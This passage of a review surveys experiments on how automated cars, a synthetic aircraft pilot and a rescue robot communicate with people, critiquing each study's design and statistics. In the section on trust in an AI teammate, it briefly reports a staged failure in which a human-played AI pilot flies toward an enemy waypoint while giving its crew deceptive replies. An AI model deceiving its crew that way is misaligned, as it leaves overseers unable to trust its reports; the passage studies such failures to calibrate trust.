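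People gave the highest trust ratings to the car that explained its actions before taking them. Explanations alone did not raise trust, because the average rating for the "before" and "after" rides was about the same as for the ride without explanations. Neither anxiety nor workload differed significantly between the rides. Asking permission didn't help much either, and people judged the car that asked to be less intelligent than the one that explained itself and went ahead. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, offers the comparison that a friend who calls ahead to say they are running late loses less trust than one who turns up late with an excuse (Newman, *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, the university's account of the study).

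The finding helped to explain why earlier experiments had seemed to conflict. Du and colleagues point out that explanations had raised trust when given before the action, while Körber and others had found no significant gain from explaining takeover requests afterwards. However, Du and colleagues paired each kind of explanation with a different set of events, and the events themselves might have affected trust. When the explanation came afterwards, for example, the car had to change lanes for a truck that had stopped abruptly. A car also cannot give seven seconds' notice of its response to something it has only just detected.

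Later work has mostly kept the advice to explain before the action, including *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 papers. *Timing Matters* cites a 2024 experiment with other AI systems in which explanations both before and after an action led to better-calibrated trust, and *What and When to Explain?* studied timing on real roads. But a choice between before and after leaves out passengers who may not want any messages from the car, such as someone halfway through a film.

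### Speaking, waiting or keeping silent

Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, compared a car that spoke at every event with one that spoke selectively. Forty-one people wore a virtual-reality headset that placed them in the front passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car. An opening in the virtual scene let them see their own hands and phone. The selective car could speak at once, wait 20 seconds or say nothing, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. When both cars spoke about an event, they played the same recording.

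Passengers spent part of the time watching the road and part using a phone. One phone task was a counting exercise with regular advertising breaks, and the other was a video without breaks. After each event, passengers rated the car's communication from 1 to 7. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the car that always spoke, and the second is for the car that spoke selectively.

| Passenger's activity | Event and its importance | Selective car's action | Interruption | Appropriateness | Usefulness |
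|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Pedestrian crossing (high) | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.66 → 4.46 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Watching the road | Roadworks (low) | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 4.37 → 4.61 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Counting task | Emergency vehicle (high) | Spoke at once | 1.90 → 2.46 | 6.05 → 6.07 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Counting task | Later arrival time (low) | Waited | 4.02 → 2.56 | 4.17 → 5.20 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
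| Video | Blocked drop-off point (high) | Waited | 4.34 → 2.51 | 4.05 → 5.00 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Video | Slight slowdown (low) | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.68 → 5.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |
| **Average** | | | 3.71 → 2.14 | 4.50 → 5.09 | 4.51 → 3.71 |

Passengers also rated their trust in the car's decision to speak or not, and the average hardly moved (4.95 and 4.96).

This pattern is partly a result of the questions, since passengers can hardly rate a message as interrupting or useful when the car doesn't give one. Almost all of the fall in usefulness came from the three events at which the selective car stayed silent.

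The two delayed messages are better evidence, because passengers heard the same words from both cars. Waiting 20 seconds lowered the interruption ratings by about 1.5 and 1.8 points and raised appropriateness by about one point, but didn't significantly change usefulness. The message about the later arrival time came during a break in the counting task, which probably made it easier to listen to. But passengers were still watching their video when they heard about the blocked drop-off point, so a break in the task can't explain that improvement. Hamid and colleagues tried only one length of delay, and it isn't clear why these passengers rated the delayed messages better.

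This is consistent with the advice to explain things early. A warning that a car is about to swerve is no use 20 seconds late, but news of a later arrival time is still useful after that delay. One participant was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely".

Passengers thought silence much more appropriate than a message when the car slowed slightly during the video, but rated it no better than speech when they were watching the road. In the latter cases, the selective car had stayed silent because passengers could see the pedestrian or the roadworks for themselves, even though one of the events was important. Apparently, passengers being able to see an event is not a sufficient reason for the car to leave it unmentioned.

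Both cars did exactly the same thing in the emergency vehicle event, which makes it a useful check. As expected, passengers rated the two cars nearly the same for appropriateness and usefulness. But they found the selective car's message slightly more interrupting, perhaps because a voice is more noticeable in a car that is usually quiet.

After each full set of rides, passengers again rated the selective car as much less disruptive (2.02 against 3.98). They also rated it higher for appropriateness, trust and satisfaction, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

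### How far the result supports adaptive communication

The researchers assigned the phone tasks and fixed the six decisions before they recruited anyone, so the selective car didn't work out anything for itself. In effect, they had weighed the risk of a surprise against that of an interruption by hand. A real car would sometimes fail to recognise that its passenger was absorbed in a video, so the experiment tests the policy under ideal conditions.

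The experiment also can't separate the effect of choosing the right events from the effect of speaking less. The selective car spoke at three of the six events, half as often as the other car. A car that kept silent at three events chosen at random would also have interrupted less, but the experiment didn't include one.

Each event also had only one selective treatment, so nobody heard a delayed message about the slight slowdown or received no message about the blocked drop-off point. Some of the difference in results between delayed messages and silence may therefore come from the events themselves.

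The participants were between 19 and 30 years old, 31 of the 41 were men, and most had never been in an automated vehicle. An older passenger who is nervous about the technology might want more information from the car, or might find a talking car more tiring.

Most importantly for shared awareness, Hamid and colleagues didn't test what passengers knew. A SAGAT-style pause after the slowdown could have shown whether the people watching the video had noticed it or knew its cause. The researchers did find that the pupils of passengers watching the road widened more during events when the car was silent, which they interpret as a sign that people still responded to what they saw. But pupils also widen with mental effort and alarm, so this doesn't show that passengers understood the event, and they may have been wondering whether the car had detected it.

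### What a passenger can infer from silence

Some passengers wondered whether the car had noticed an event when it stayed silent. One valued an announcement because it "confirms that the car noticed the event too", and trusted the car's decisions least when it kept silent. Another said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Others were glad not to hear a description of things they could see through the windscreen. None of these passengers could tell from silence alone whether the car had missed a pedestrian or had detected one and not announced it. A driver supervising a car that announces only some events faces the same ambiguity.

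Which interpretation seems more likely depends on what the passenger already believes about the car. Suppose that a selective car mentions half of the pedestrians it detects, and that a passenger can see a pedestrian but hears nothing. A passenger who believes that the car detects 99% of pedestrians should put the chance that it has missed this one at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 2%.

A passenger who believes that the car detects only 80% should put it at

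0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 33%.

A car that announced every pedestrian it detected would remove this doubt and reassure the second passenger, but it would probably bore the first.

The results of *When2Talk* fit this account well. Before the rides, participants rated their trust in automated vehicles from 1 to 7, averaging 3.5. Those who started with more trust were more favourable to the selective car. The correlation between initial trust and the selective car's advantage in appropriateness was 0.79, which is very high for a study of this kind. The correlation was strong where the car kept silent and also present where it waited, but it was not significant at the one event where the car spoke immediately. Initial trust also did not correlate significantly with how interrupting participants found the messages. So trusting and distrustful passengers broadly agreed that speech interrupted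 them but disagreed about whether the interruption was worth it.

Average trust therefore stayed the same even though the selective car had opposite effects on people with high and low initial trust. A straight line fitted to the results implies that someone who started with a trust of 5 would rate their trust in the selective car's decisions a little over one point higher than in those of the car that always spoke, while someone who started at 2 would rate it a little over one point lower. A similar estimate implies that people whose initial trust was below about 2.8 would find the selective car less appropriate than the one that always spoke.

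This is better evidence for fitting messages to the person than the takeover studies provide, because the same policy suited some people and not others. The car may not need to monitor passengers to do this, since a few questions before the first ride predicted their preference well, and one participant asked for the option of a quieter setting.

But giving passengers only as much information as they prefer can leave excessive trust uncorrected, because those most content with silence are those who already trust the car. This matters little for a passenger but a great deal for a supervising driver, so designers shouldn't use the same policy in a Level 2 car.

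When the car gives no message, its movements can still help passengers judge whether it has detected a hazard. In the experiment, the car gave way to the pedestrian, which was fairly good evidence that it had detected something. But passengers get this evidence only when the car starts to brake, and an anxious passenger will want it a moment earlier. The evidence is also incomplete, since a car may slow for a red light without having detected the person stepping off the kerb.

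Hamid and colleagues suggest separating acknowledgement from explanation. A short sound or symbol could confirm that the car has detected something important, and details could come later or be left out. The pairs in Knoblich and Jordan's tracking task needed only a tone to coordinate, so a signal with very little content may be enough here. Several participants proposed a similar signal, but the experiment didn't include one. Such a signal would probably work best for a few important kinds of event, since a chime for every parked car would bring back the annoyance that the selective policy removed.

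### When the explanation is wrong

A message must also be correct to reassure passengers. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people short online videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person watched nine scenes three times each, with a different explanation each time. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian who was crossing. The first version explained this correctly. In the second, the car gave the wrong reason, saying it was braking for a cyclist. In the third, it also got the action wrong, saying it was merging right for a cyclist. The driving was identical in all three versions and always safe.

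| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People disliked wrong explanations and also lost confidence in the car's driving, although they had watched the same driving each time. Kaufman and colleagues had not expected the loss of confidence, but it may be reasonable. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist could misjudge how fast the pedestrian will move, and a passenger can't tell from one safe stop that the error is harmless.

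Whether the inference is correct depends on the car's software. If the same software identifies the pedestrian for both the driving and the explanation, a wrong explanation is evidence of a fault that could affect the driving. If separate software writes the explanation afterwards, the driving system may have identified the pedestrian correctly. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that separate indicators could help passengers judge each system separately, but warn that this could mislead people if the systems are connected.

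The researchers also sorted the wrongly described actions by whether the car would have crashed if it had done what it announced. When it would have crashed, confidence in its driving and satisfaction with the explanation were both about 0.45 points lower than for the other wrong descriptions. The drop in comfort was slightly smaller and not quite statistically significant. The comparison is between different scenes, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

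This kind of harm is different from the danger of the scene itself, which participants rated separately. In more dangerous scenes, they were less willing to rely on the car, whatever it told them. But a wrong reason reduced their comfort less in those scenes than in safer ones. This pattern did not hold when the car also described its action wrongly, so it is hard to infer when accuracy matters most.

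After the researchers controlled for danger, people were also more willing to rely on the car as the driving got harder. Perhaps they doubted that they could do better themselves. If so, a question about relying on the car partly measures people's confidence in their own driving.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much mistakes would matter on an ordinary ride. Participants saw the same scene with correct and incorrect explanations, which made the mistakes easy to spot, and two-thirds of the videos contained a mistake. A passenger looking at a phone might never notice that an explanation had mislabeled a pedestrian as a cyclist. Even after seeing these mistakes, participants trusted self-driving cars in general about as much as before, although they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

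Kaufman and colleagues advise manufacturers to make sure that explanations are accurate or possibly leave them out. Ensuring accuracy is sound advice, but supporting the advice to omit explanations would require comparing wrong explanations with none, and every video included an explanation. A car whose explanations are right 99 times in 100 might still be better for passengers than one that gives none.

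### Hiding mistakes behind vague words

A car can avoid many visible mistakes by being less specific. If it reports a "vehicle" ahead, it is right whether the vehicle is a car or a van. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested whether passengers would feel safer with this kind of vagueness. At Oxford, 39 people took three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each:

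- **Vague.** The car spoke only of "vehicles", "road users" and "traffic signs".
- **Specific, mostly right.** It named what it had detected, such as a motorbike or a red light, and one of its 22 statements was wrong.
- **Specific, often wrong.** It used the same detailed style, but 12 of its 24 statements were wrong. For instance, it announced that a green traffic light was switched off.

None of the mistakes affected the driving. Passengers rated their feelings on seven-point scales after each ride.

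| Ride | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, mostly right | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, often wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

The vague car made passengers feel no safer than the specific car that was mostly right, although the researchers had expected it to. Some passengers found the vague car's explanations unintelligible, and one wanted it to specify whether the traffic light was red or green. A single mistake, such as calling a car a van, did no detectable harm, but passengers were significantly more anxious with the specific car that was wrong half the time than with either of the others. They also felt a stronger urge to take over from it than from the vague car, although the difference in this urge between the two specific cars could be due to chance.

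These figures suggest that general words help little when a car detects things well. When it detects them badly, general words can reassure passengers, but the reassurance is misleading. One passenger felt less anxious with the general words because they were correct, which made the car seem to understand its surroundings better. That impression came from the wording, and more specific words might have shown the same passenger that the car was confusing pedestrians with cyclists.

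The comparison is imperfect because each style of explanation had its own route, and the researchers didn't match the hidden errors on the vague ride to those on either of the other two. The 50% error rate was also deliberately unrealistic. The result at 5% is more relevant to real cars, but it is based on one mistake that some passengers may not have noticed.

Omeiza and colleagues recommend explanations that adapt to how much detail different people need. The car could also adapt to its own uncertainty by using the most specific term its detection reliably supports. It would report a "cyclist" when the detection is clear and "someone in the road" when it isn't. Passengers would then hear fewer mistakes, and a vague phrase would indicate uncertainty instead of hiding it. None of the three cars did this, so the experiment can't show whether passengers would notice the difference or find it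 reassuring.

### Trusting a car and leaving it in charge

All of these studies rely on ratings, and people may rate a car as more trustworthy without being more willing to let it drive. *Information vs situation* (2025), an online experiment from Uppsala University, asked about both trust and willingness to let the car drive. Its 206 participants, all with driving licences, looked at still images and imagined themselves in the driver's seat, so they were not strictly passengers. Half saw a simple display with a map and the car's speed. The other half also saw the data the car was using and the action it recommended.

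Each participant experienced two scenarios. In one, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway and the automated car braked hard. In the other, the automated car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view from behind some trees. At each stage, participants chose what they would do. The researchers converted the answers into a level of autonomy from 0 (taking over the driving) to 3 (doing something else, such as checking a phone).

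On the motorway, people with the detailed display trusted the car more but gave it no more autonomy. In the suburb, the detailed display affected both trust and autonomy at only one point, when the car had slowed but the school was still hidden. The effect was small. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one with the detailed display would have granted more autonomy about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

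On the motorway, people could see the other car cutting in, so the display added little that they needed to know to decide. In the suburb, they couldn't see why their own car was slowing, and without the display it seemed to be malfunctioning. This difference may explain when the effect appeared. The experiment didn't test that explanation directly, since the two stories also differed in danger and in much else. But the result is consistent with the idea that information changes what people do when it fills a gap in what they know, and otherwise mostly changes how they feel about the car.

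The two displays came from an earlier workshop in which the Uppsala researchers asked 11 people to design a display together. The group couldn't agree on a single design. Some wanted the car to communicate only in an emergency, while others wanted to be able to check at any moment how it was interpreting the road.

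## Experiments with aircraft crews and robot teams

Experiments with crews of remotely piloted aircraft can test whether a message helps people do a job, which experiments with passengers can't. Each crew member has information that another needs, and the crew can miss a photograph if a message arrives late.

### A crew of three with a computer as pilot

Researchers in Arizona run a simulated ground station for such an aircraft. Three crew members sit at separate consoles and have 40 minutes to photograph a series of ground targets. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each waypoint. The pilot flies the aircraft. The photographer operates the camera, and the pictures are usable only if the aircraft's speed and altitude suit the camera's settings.

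For each target, the navigator should first give the pilot the waypoint details. The pilot and photographer then agree on a speed and altitude. After taking the picture, the photographer tells the others whether it is good, so that they can move on. Timing matters because the aircraft has to reach the agreed speed and altitude before it gets to the target.

A navigator who sends the pilot details without being asked needs only one message. If the pilot has to ask for them, the crew needs a question and an answer, and each takes time to arrive. In an early experiment with 20 crews, half spoke over an intercom and half typed. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message, and shorter delays were associated with better scores.

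*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a computer program that piloted an aircraft, read typed messages and wrote its own. The US Air Force Research Laboratory had built the program as a model of human thinking, with 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it averaged 889 points out of 1,000, more than most human pilots score in this task.

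In the main experiment, 30 crews each flew five missions. Ten crews had the program as their pilot, and ten had a novice recruited in the same way as the rest of the crew. The other ten had an expert, one of the experimenters, who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. Crews started each mission with 1,000 points and lost points for missed targets, slow photography and time spent with an alarm on.

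| Average result | Computer pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Experimenters' rating of teamwork (1–5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

The program did much worse with people than it had with software partners. Its scores varied about three times as much as the novices'. In four missions it stopped responding to its crew, so the researchers had to estimate the scores for those missions statistically. Its results with predictable partners were evidently a poor guide to how it would do in a real crew.

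Crews with the computer pilot were significantly less efficient at each target than crews with a novice human pilot, but their overall scores were not significantly different. Cooke and colleagues describe this performance as comparable to that of all-human crews. With only ten crews in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference in overall scores in either direction.

The expert's crews did best on every measure in the table, and only their scores improved with practice. The researchers credit the expert's well-timed questions and messages, and suggest that a program that communicated the same way could train human crews. However, the expert also flew the aircraft better. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a pilot who flew just as well but offered information only when asked.

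### Awareness measured by what the crew does

Cooke and colleagues measured the crews' situation awareness without asking them questions. During each mission they introduced "roadblocks", such as a target that wasn't in the original plan, and recorded whether the crew dealt with them. The crew could succeed only if whoever learned of the change told the right colleague in time. This method fits a theory Cooke helped to develop, that a team's thinking takes place in its interactions.

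The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times higher for the expert's crews than for the novices' crews, and about seven times higher than for the computer pilot's crews. The difference between the novices' crews and the computer pilot's crews could be due to chance.

These results closely follow the performance results, partly because of the method. A crew that knows about a new target but reaches it too late gets the same score as a crew that never noticed it. The roadblocks are a good test of whether information reached the right person and led to action, but they can't provide separate evidence that awareness improves performance, because they measure awareness through performance.

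In *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019) reach a less favourable conclusion about the computer pilot. They found that crews with the program coordinated less well around roadblocks than all-human crews, and they attribute the program's crews' poorer awareness to a failure to anticipate each other's needs. But the all-human crews included those with the expert, which may account for much of the gap. Both publications describe the same 30 crews, as does *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), so the three don't report independent experiments.

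The roadblocks measure team awareness and not shared awareness, because nobody compared what two members knew. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) observe in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that researchers who study human-machine teams use the two terms interchangeably.

Humr and colleagues also argue that autonomous systems cannot develop shared awareness with people, partly because the systems can't reason about what would happen if things were different. This claim seems too strong, since GOMA does a simple version of that reasoning when it compares a person's likely plan with and without a piece of information.

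### Offering information and asking for it

The computer pilot could ask for what it needed but rarely anticipated what the navigator and photographer needed. Status updates, such as a pilot telling the photographer the current altitude, are a simple form of pushing information. Crews with the computer pilot exchanged about 15 of them per mission, compared with 19 in crews with novice pilots and 26 in crews with the expert pilot.

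Questions about other members' status, a form of pulling, fell from about 14 in the first mission to 7 in the fifth in the novices' crews, and from 18 to 13 in the expert's crews. Such a drop would be expected as people learn what their colleagues need and offer it before anyone asks. In the computer pilot's crews, the number stayed just below 6 throughout.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the computer pilot's crews pulled more information than they pushed. The counts don't support this very well, because there were about 15 status updates and only 6 questions. The crews did repeat requests slightly more often than the other crews, but less than once per mission on average. It is more accurate to say that they both pushed and pulled less information than the others, as Demir, McNeese and Cooke also found in their 2017 analysis.

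The same 2017 analysis found that pushing had a stronger positive association with performance than pulling did, which makes sense in a task where every request adds a delay. But crews that are doing well also have more time to think about what their colleagues need, so some of the association may exist because good performance leads to more pushing. The expert improved the flow of information partly by asking questions, so pulling at the right moment can be useful too.

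The research group's most interesting claim is that the pilot's habits spread to the rest of the crew. The group argues that when a pilot volunteers no information, the navigator and photographer have little to build on and come to volunteer less themselves over several missions. The crew totals fit this claim but don't establish it, because one quiet member lowers the total even if the other two behave as they would in any other crew. Separate counts for the human members, compared across the three kinds of pilot, would be better evidence.

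### How people changed their messages for the program

The program also couldn't work out which waypoint a message referred to if the details were split across several messages. The researchers therefore told participants to put everything about a waypoint into a single message, including its name, altitude limits, speed limits and radius (how close the aircraft had to come). All 30 crews received this instruction, even those with a human pilot.

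*How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium and Restrictions* (Bibyk, Blaha and Myers, 2021) compared these crews' messages with those from two earlier experiments in which crews could communicate freely. In the earlier experiments, navigators often left out limits that didn't apply to a waypoint. Most also settled on a preferred order for the details, often during the first mission, and the order varied between crews.

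With the instruction, navigators mentioned every limit about 90% of the time, compared with 40–50% in the earlier crews that spoke over an intercom. Nearly all the navigators also listed the limits in the same order (speed, altitude, radius), probably because they copied the example in their instructions.

The lost variety may have mattered, because such routines are a form of common ground. A navigator in this task might type "s 200-500 a 1000-2000 r 5", which is meaningless to an outsider but gives a practised pilot the speed, altitude and radius at a glance. A pilot who knows the navigator's habits can also tell that a missing altitude means there is no altitude limit. Bibyk and colleagues suggest that the freedom to develop such routines may have helped the earlier typing crews outperform some of the 30 crews in the main experiment, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

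If they are right, the comparison between the novice and the computer pilot favored the computer more than it appears to, because the novices' crews were following an unnecessary rule that may have slowed them down.

Current language models can easily connect details that arrive in separate messages, so this limitation applies to an older kind of program. But a system that is better at language doesn't necessarily choose better messages, as CoELA showed in the tests of GOMA.

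### When a person plays the machine

Building a software teammate takes years, so researchers often have a person play the part, a technique called the "Wizard of Oz" method. Participants believe they are working with a program, while a trained experimenter in another room follows a script. In a keynote talk on the project, Cooke argued that the method lets concerns about teamwork drive the development of autonomous systems. It also lets an experimenter produce the same failure at the same moment for every crew. The method can show how people respond to a machine that behaves in a certain way, but not whether anyone can build such a machine.

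According to Demir and colleagues, the expert pilot in the main experiment was an experimenter imitating a program that had only a limited range of messages but sent them at the right time. The expert's crews still did best, which suggests that a machine doesn't need to converse fluently to be a good teammate in this task.

An earlier experiment tested whether people's beliefs about the pilot matter. All twenty crews had a human participant as their pilot, but in half of them the researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was a computer. Those crews scored 256 on average, almost the same as the other crews' 259. But people who had been told that the pilot was a computer rated it more highly as a team member and were keener to work with it again.

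When Cooke and colleagues asked these people afterwards whether they had suspected that the pilot was human, 90% said yes, though the researchers acknowledge that the question itself probably prompted some of them to say so. Still, people liked a "computer" teammate more without working any better with it, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments that rely on ratings.

### Communication when something fails

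A later experiment in the same simulator examined how 22 crews coped with failures while an experimenter played an AI pilot. Some failures blanked out part of a crew member's display, so that they had to get the information from a colleague. In others the pilot malfunctioned, such as by asking the same question repeatedly or flying on before the photographer had taken the picture.

The researchers sorted the crews into three groups by performance. The best crews offered information roughly 1.2 times a minute in normal conditions, 1.6 times during display failures and 2.0 times when the pilot misbehaved. The weakest crews' rate rose from 0.9 in normal conditions to 1.4 during display failures, but only to 1.5 when the pilot misbehaved.

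The best crews also asked about twice as many questions per minute when the pilot misbehaved as they did in normal conditions. The researchers had expected good crews to ask fewer questions under pressure and volunteer more information. Asking fewer questions over time may show that a crew is learning to anticipate, but a sudden increase may be the right response. A machine that used questions as a sign of poor teamwork would therefore need to consider what else was happening.

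Part of the link between communication and success follows from the study's design, because the researchers sorted the crews partly by how many failures they overcame, and a crew could overcome a failure only by exchanging information. The total number of messages did not differ significantly between the three groups, though, so talking more was not enough.

### Does offering information early earn trust?

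A teammate who offers useful information before being asked seems likely to earn trust. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues looked for this link in 30 crews in which a person played the AI pilot. Each crew flew one normal mission and then four with failures. The navigator and photographer rated their trust in each teammate after the first and last missions.

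People generally offered more information during the missions with failures, and most of it went from the navigator to the pilot. Trust in the AI pilot fell. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that offering information was associated with greater trust between the two humans but not in the AI.

This can't show whether a machine earns trust by offering information early, because the AI pilot's script only allowed it to answer questions about its own role. The researchers observed that people offered the AI more information while trusting it less. They probably did so because it needed more help.

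The fall in trust was also reasonable. In one of the failures, the AI pilot flew towards an enemy waypoint while giving its crew deceptive replies. If trust had stayed the same after that, it would have been badly calibrated.

The finding about human teammates is uncertain too. According to the paper's summary, trust between them rose during the failures, but in one of the detailed results, the navigator trusted the photographer significantly more in the normal mission. The normal mission also always came first, so the effects of the failures are mixed with the effects of several hours of working together.

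A direct test would be fairly simple with this method. The experimenter could volunteer useful information to half of the crews and wait for questions from the other half, with the same flying and the same failures in both. It would also be worth having the AI occasionally give wrong information, since early information ought to increase trust only if it is reliable.

### A rescue robot that communicates in four ways

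The aircraft experiments varied the pilot's whole way of working. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) kept a robot's behaviour the same and varied what it communicated. They also varied interdependence, or how much the person's and the robot's work depended on each other.

Seventy-two people took part online. Each controlled a character on a two-dimensional map with nine areas and worked with RescueBot, a software robot that followed fixed rules and was not controlled by a person. Each pair had ten minutes to find eight injured people and animals among 28 figures and bring them to a collection point in the right order. Participants communicated with the robot by pressing buttons, for example to report which area they were searching.

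Every participant did the task in two forms. With low interdependence, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and a separate collection point, so they could work almost independently. With high interdependence, they shared all eight victims and one collection point. The robot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from injured girls, so it had to ask for help.

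Each participant worked with one of four versions of the robot:

- **Silent.** It communicated only to ask for help that it needed.
- **Transparent.** It also reported what it was doing and had found, such as that it was moving to a certain area.
- **Explainable.** It gave the same reports with reasons, such as that it was moving there to pick up a certain victim.
- **Adaptive.** It started with reasons but left out most of them once it had given them.

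The adaptive robot also changed its messages when less than five minutes remained. It stopped reporting that it was searching an area or carrying a victim to the collection point, but continued to give its reasons for moving to an area.

The robot adapted to the time left and to what it had already explained. It didn't estimate what the person knew, where they were looking or how busy they were. The second time, someone who had understood the first explanation badly would have received the same shorter message as someone who had understood it well. The robot therefore skipped the estimating and comparing steps at the start of the adaptive communication loop.

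Verhagen and colleagues measured awareness with SAGAT. They paused each task twice and asked eight questions about the robot, such as where it was, what it was doing and which victims it had found. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Robot | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |
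| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |

When interdependence was low, people working with any of the three robots that reported their actions had much better awareness than people working with the silent one. Seven of the eight questions had five possible answers, so guessing would get about 20% of them right. People with the silent robot therefore knew practically nothing about what it was doing. They also had little need to know, since they could rescue their own four victims without it.

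With high interdependence, only the explainable robot was significantly better than the silent one. This doesn't show that it was better than the adaptive robot, which scored only two points less. The published averages and spreads imply that, after correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value was roughly 0.08 for the adaptive robot's advantage over the silent one and 0.03 for the explainable robot's, on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05.

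### Why the adaptive robot had little to gain

The adaptive messages produced no better awareness than good fixed ones. This is fair evidence about one simple rule for shortening messages, but it isn't enough to judge adapting to a person in general.

Shortening messages helps mainly when long ones are a burden, and in this experiment they apparently weren't. Verhagen and colleagues found no evidence that the robot's communication style affected workload, and people who received full explanations throughout did not report a higher workload than the others. The adaptive robot might do better in a task where reading a message takes attention away from something urgent.

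One could also see the result as mildly favourable to the adaptive robot, because it produced about the same awareness as the explainable robot with less text. But each group had only 18 people, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate difference between the two.

People trusted the silent robot less than the other three and felt that they understood it less well. The other three did not differ significantly on either measure. Team performance did not differ significantly between the four styles.

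Reliance, defined as the share of victims that the person found first but the robot rescued, was a partial exception. People relied more on the adaptive robot than on the transparent or silent one, and more on the explainable robot than on the silent one. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people who knew why the robot was going somewhere were more willing to leave that job to it. This may have improved the division of work, but performance didn't improve significantly, so the extra reliance wasn't clearly an advantage.

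### Awareness from working closely together

The largest differences in the table come from how closely the work was linked. Even with the silent robot, people answered 56% of the questions correctly when the work was closely linked, compared with 18% when it wasn't. Verhagen and colleagues think that people pay more attention to a robot when they need to know what it is doing. If so, depending on a partner raises awareness regardless of what the partner communicates.

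Some of the increase, however, comes from a change in the test. Three of the eight questions differed between the two forms of the task. For example, people had to predict the robot's next action when interdependence was low, but when it was high they had to name the victims that the robot couldn't carry and those it couldn't identify. These limits were permanent, and even the silent version of the robot revealed them whenever it asked for help.

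The three questions that differ between the two forms of the task make up 37.5% of the score. If people had got all three wrong in one form and right in the other, that alone would explain almost all of the 38-point rise with the silent robot. Such an extreme case is unlikely, so closer work probably did raise awareness to some extent. The five questions common to both forms would provide a much better estimate, but Verhagen and colleagues give only the overall percentages.

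The performance results give more support to the joint action argument, under which awareness should matter more when partners depend on each other. When interdependence was low, team performance was 0.10 points higher for each additional percentage point of awareness. When interdependence was high, it was 0.27 points higher, and the difference between the two increases was statistically significant.

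The effect is still modest. When interdependence was high, awareness was about 15 points higher with the explainable robot than with the silent one, which corresponds to about four points of performance (15 × 0.27). Because the link between awareness and performance is a correlation, some of it may reflect people's general skill at the game.

Working closely together also lowered trust and team performance and raised average workload from 34.5 to 39.4 on a 100-point scale. The closely linked task was harder, and the robot's limitations created extra work, so these results may have little to do with interdependence itself. A robot that helped people with things they couldn't do might have raised trust.

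People's messages followed a pattern similar to the one the aircraft researchers had proposed. When the work became more closely linked, people sent significantly more messages to the transparent, explainable and adaptive robots, but not to the silent one. People may therefore communicate more when their partner communicates with them. That would matter for any system that needs information from its human partner, such as a car that asks its driver about a construction site.

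## On-road trials and crash investigations

Almost all of the experiments so far took place in simulators, games or online videos, where a mistake couldn't hurt anyone. Trials in moving vehicles add real motion and some sense of risk, but researchers still can't let a car crash to test who notices the danger. Evidence on that comes from investigators' reconstructions of real crashes.

### Showing passengers what the car perceives

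*What and When to Explain?* (2023) reports an early on-road test in which passengers saw visual explanations through mixed-reality equipment, which adds computer graphics to a person's view. The researchers compared explanations of what the car perceived, what it was attending to, and both. They also compared explanations that were always visible with ones that appeared only in risky situations.

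Showing passengers what the car detected improved perceived usability, trust, safety and situational awareness without adding to their mental load, even though the display gave no reasons. This agrees with the simulator experiment on silent failures, in which drivers who saw only the car's detections rated their own awareness highest. If the awareness results here are also self-ratings, as the word "perceived" suggests, they may not reflect how aware passengers actually were.

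The researchers also suggest using estimated traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, particularly when passengers have too much information. This adapts to the road, whereas the selective car in *When2Talk* also took account of what the passenger was doing. But if the software underestimates a hazard, the display stays blank just when a person supervising the car most needs to see that the software has missed something.

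### Conversation as a remedy for fatigue

A driver who only has to take over when asked may have so little to do that they become drowsy. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a talking car could help. Forty people each sat at the wheel of a Level 3 prototype on a closed test track, with a safety driver beside them. They first spent half an hour watching videos and responding to three takeover requests. The safety driver then turned the videos off, and the car drove seven monotonous laps of three minutes each.

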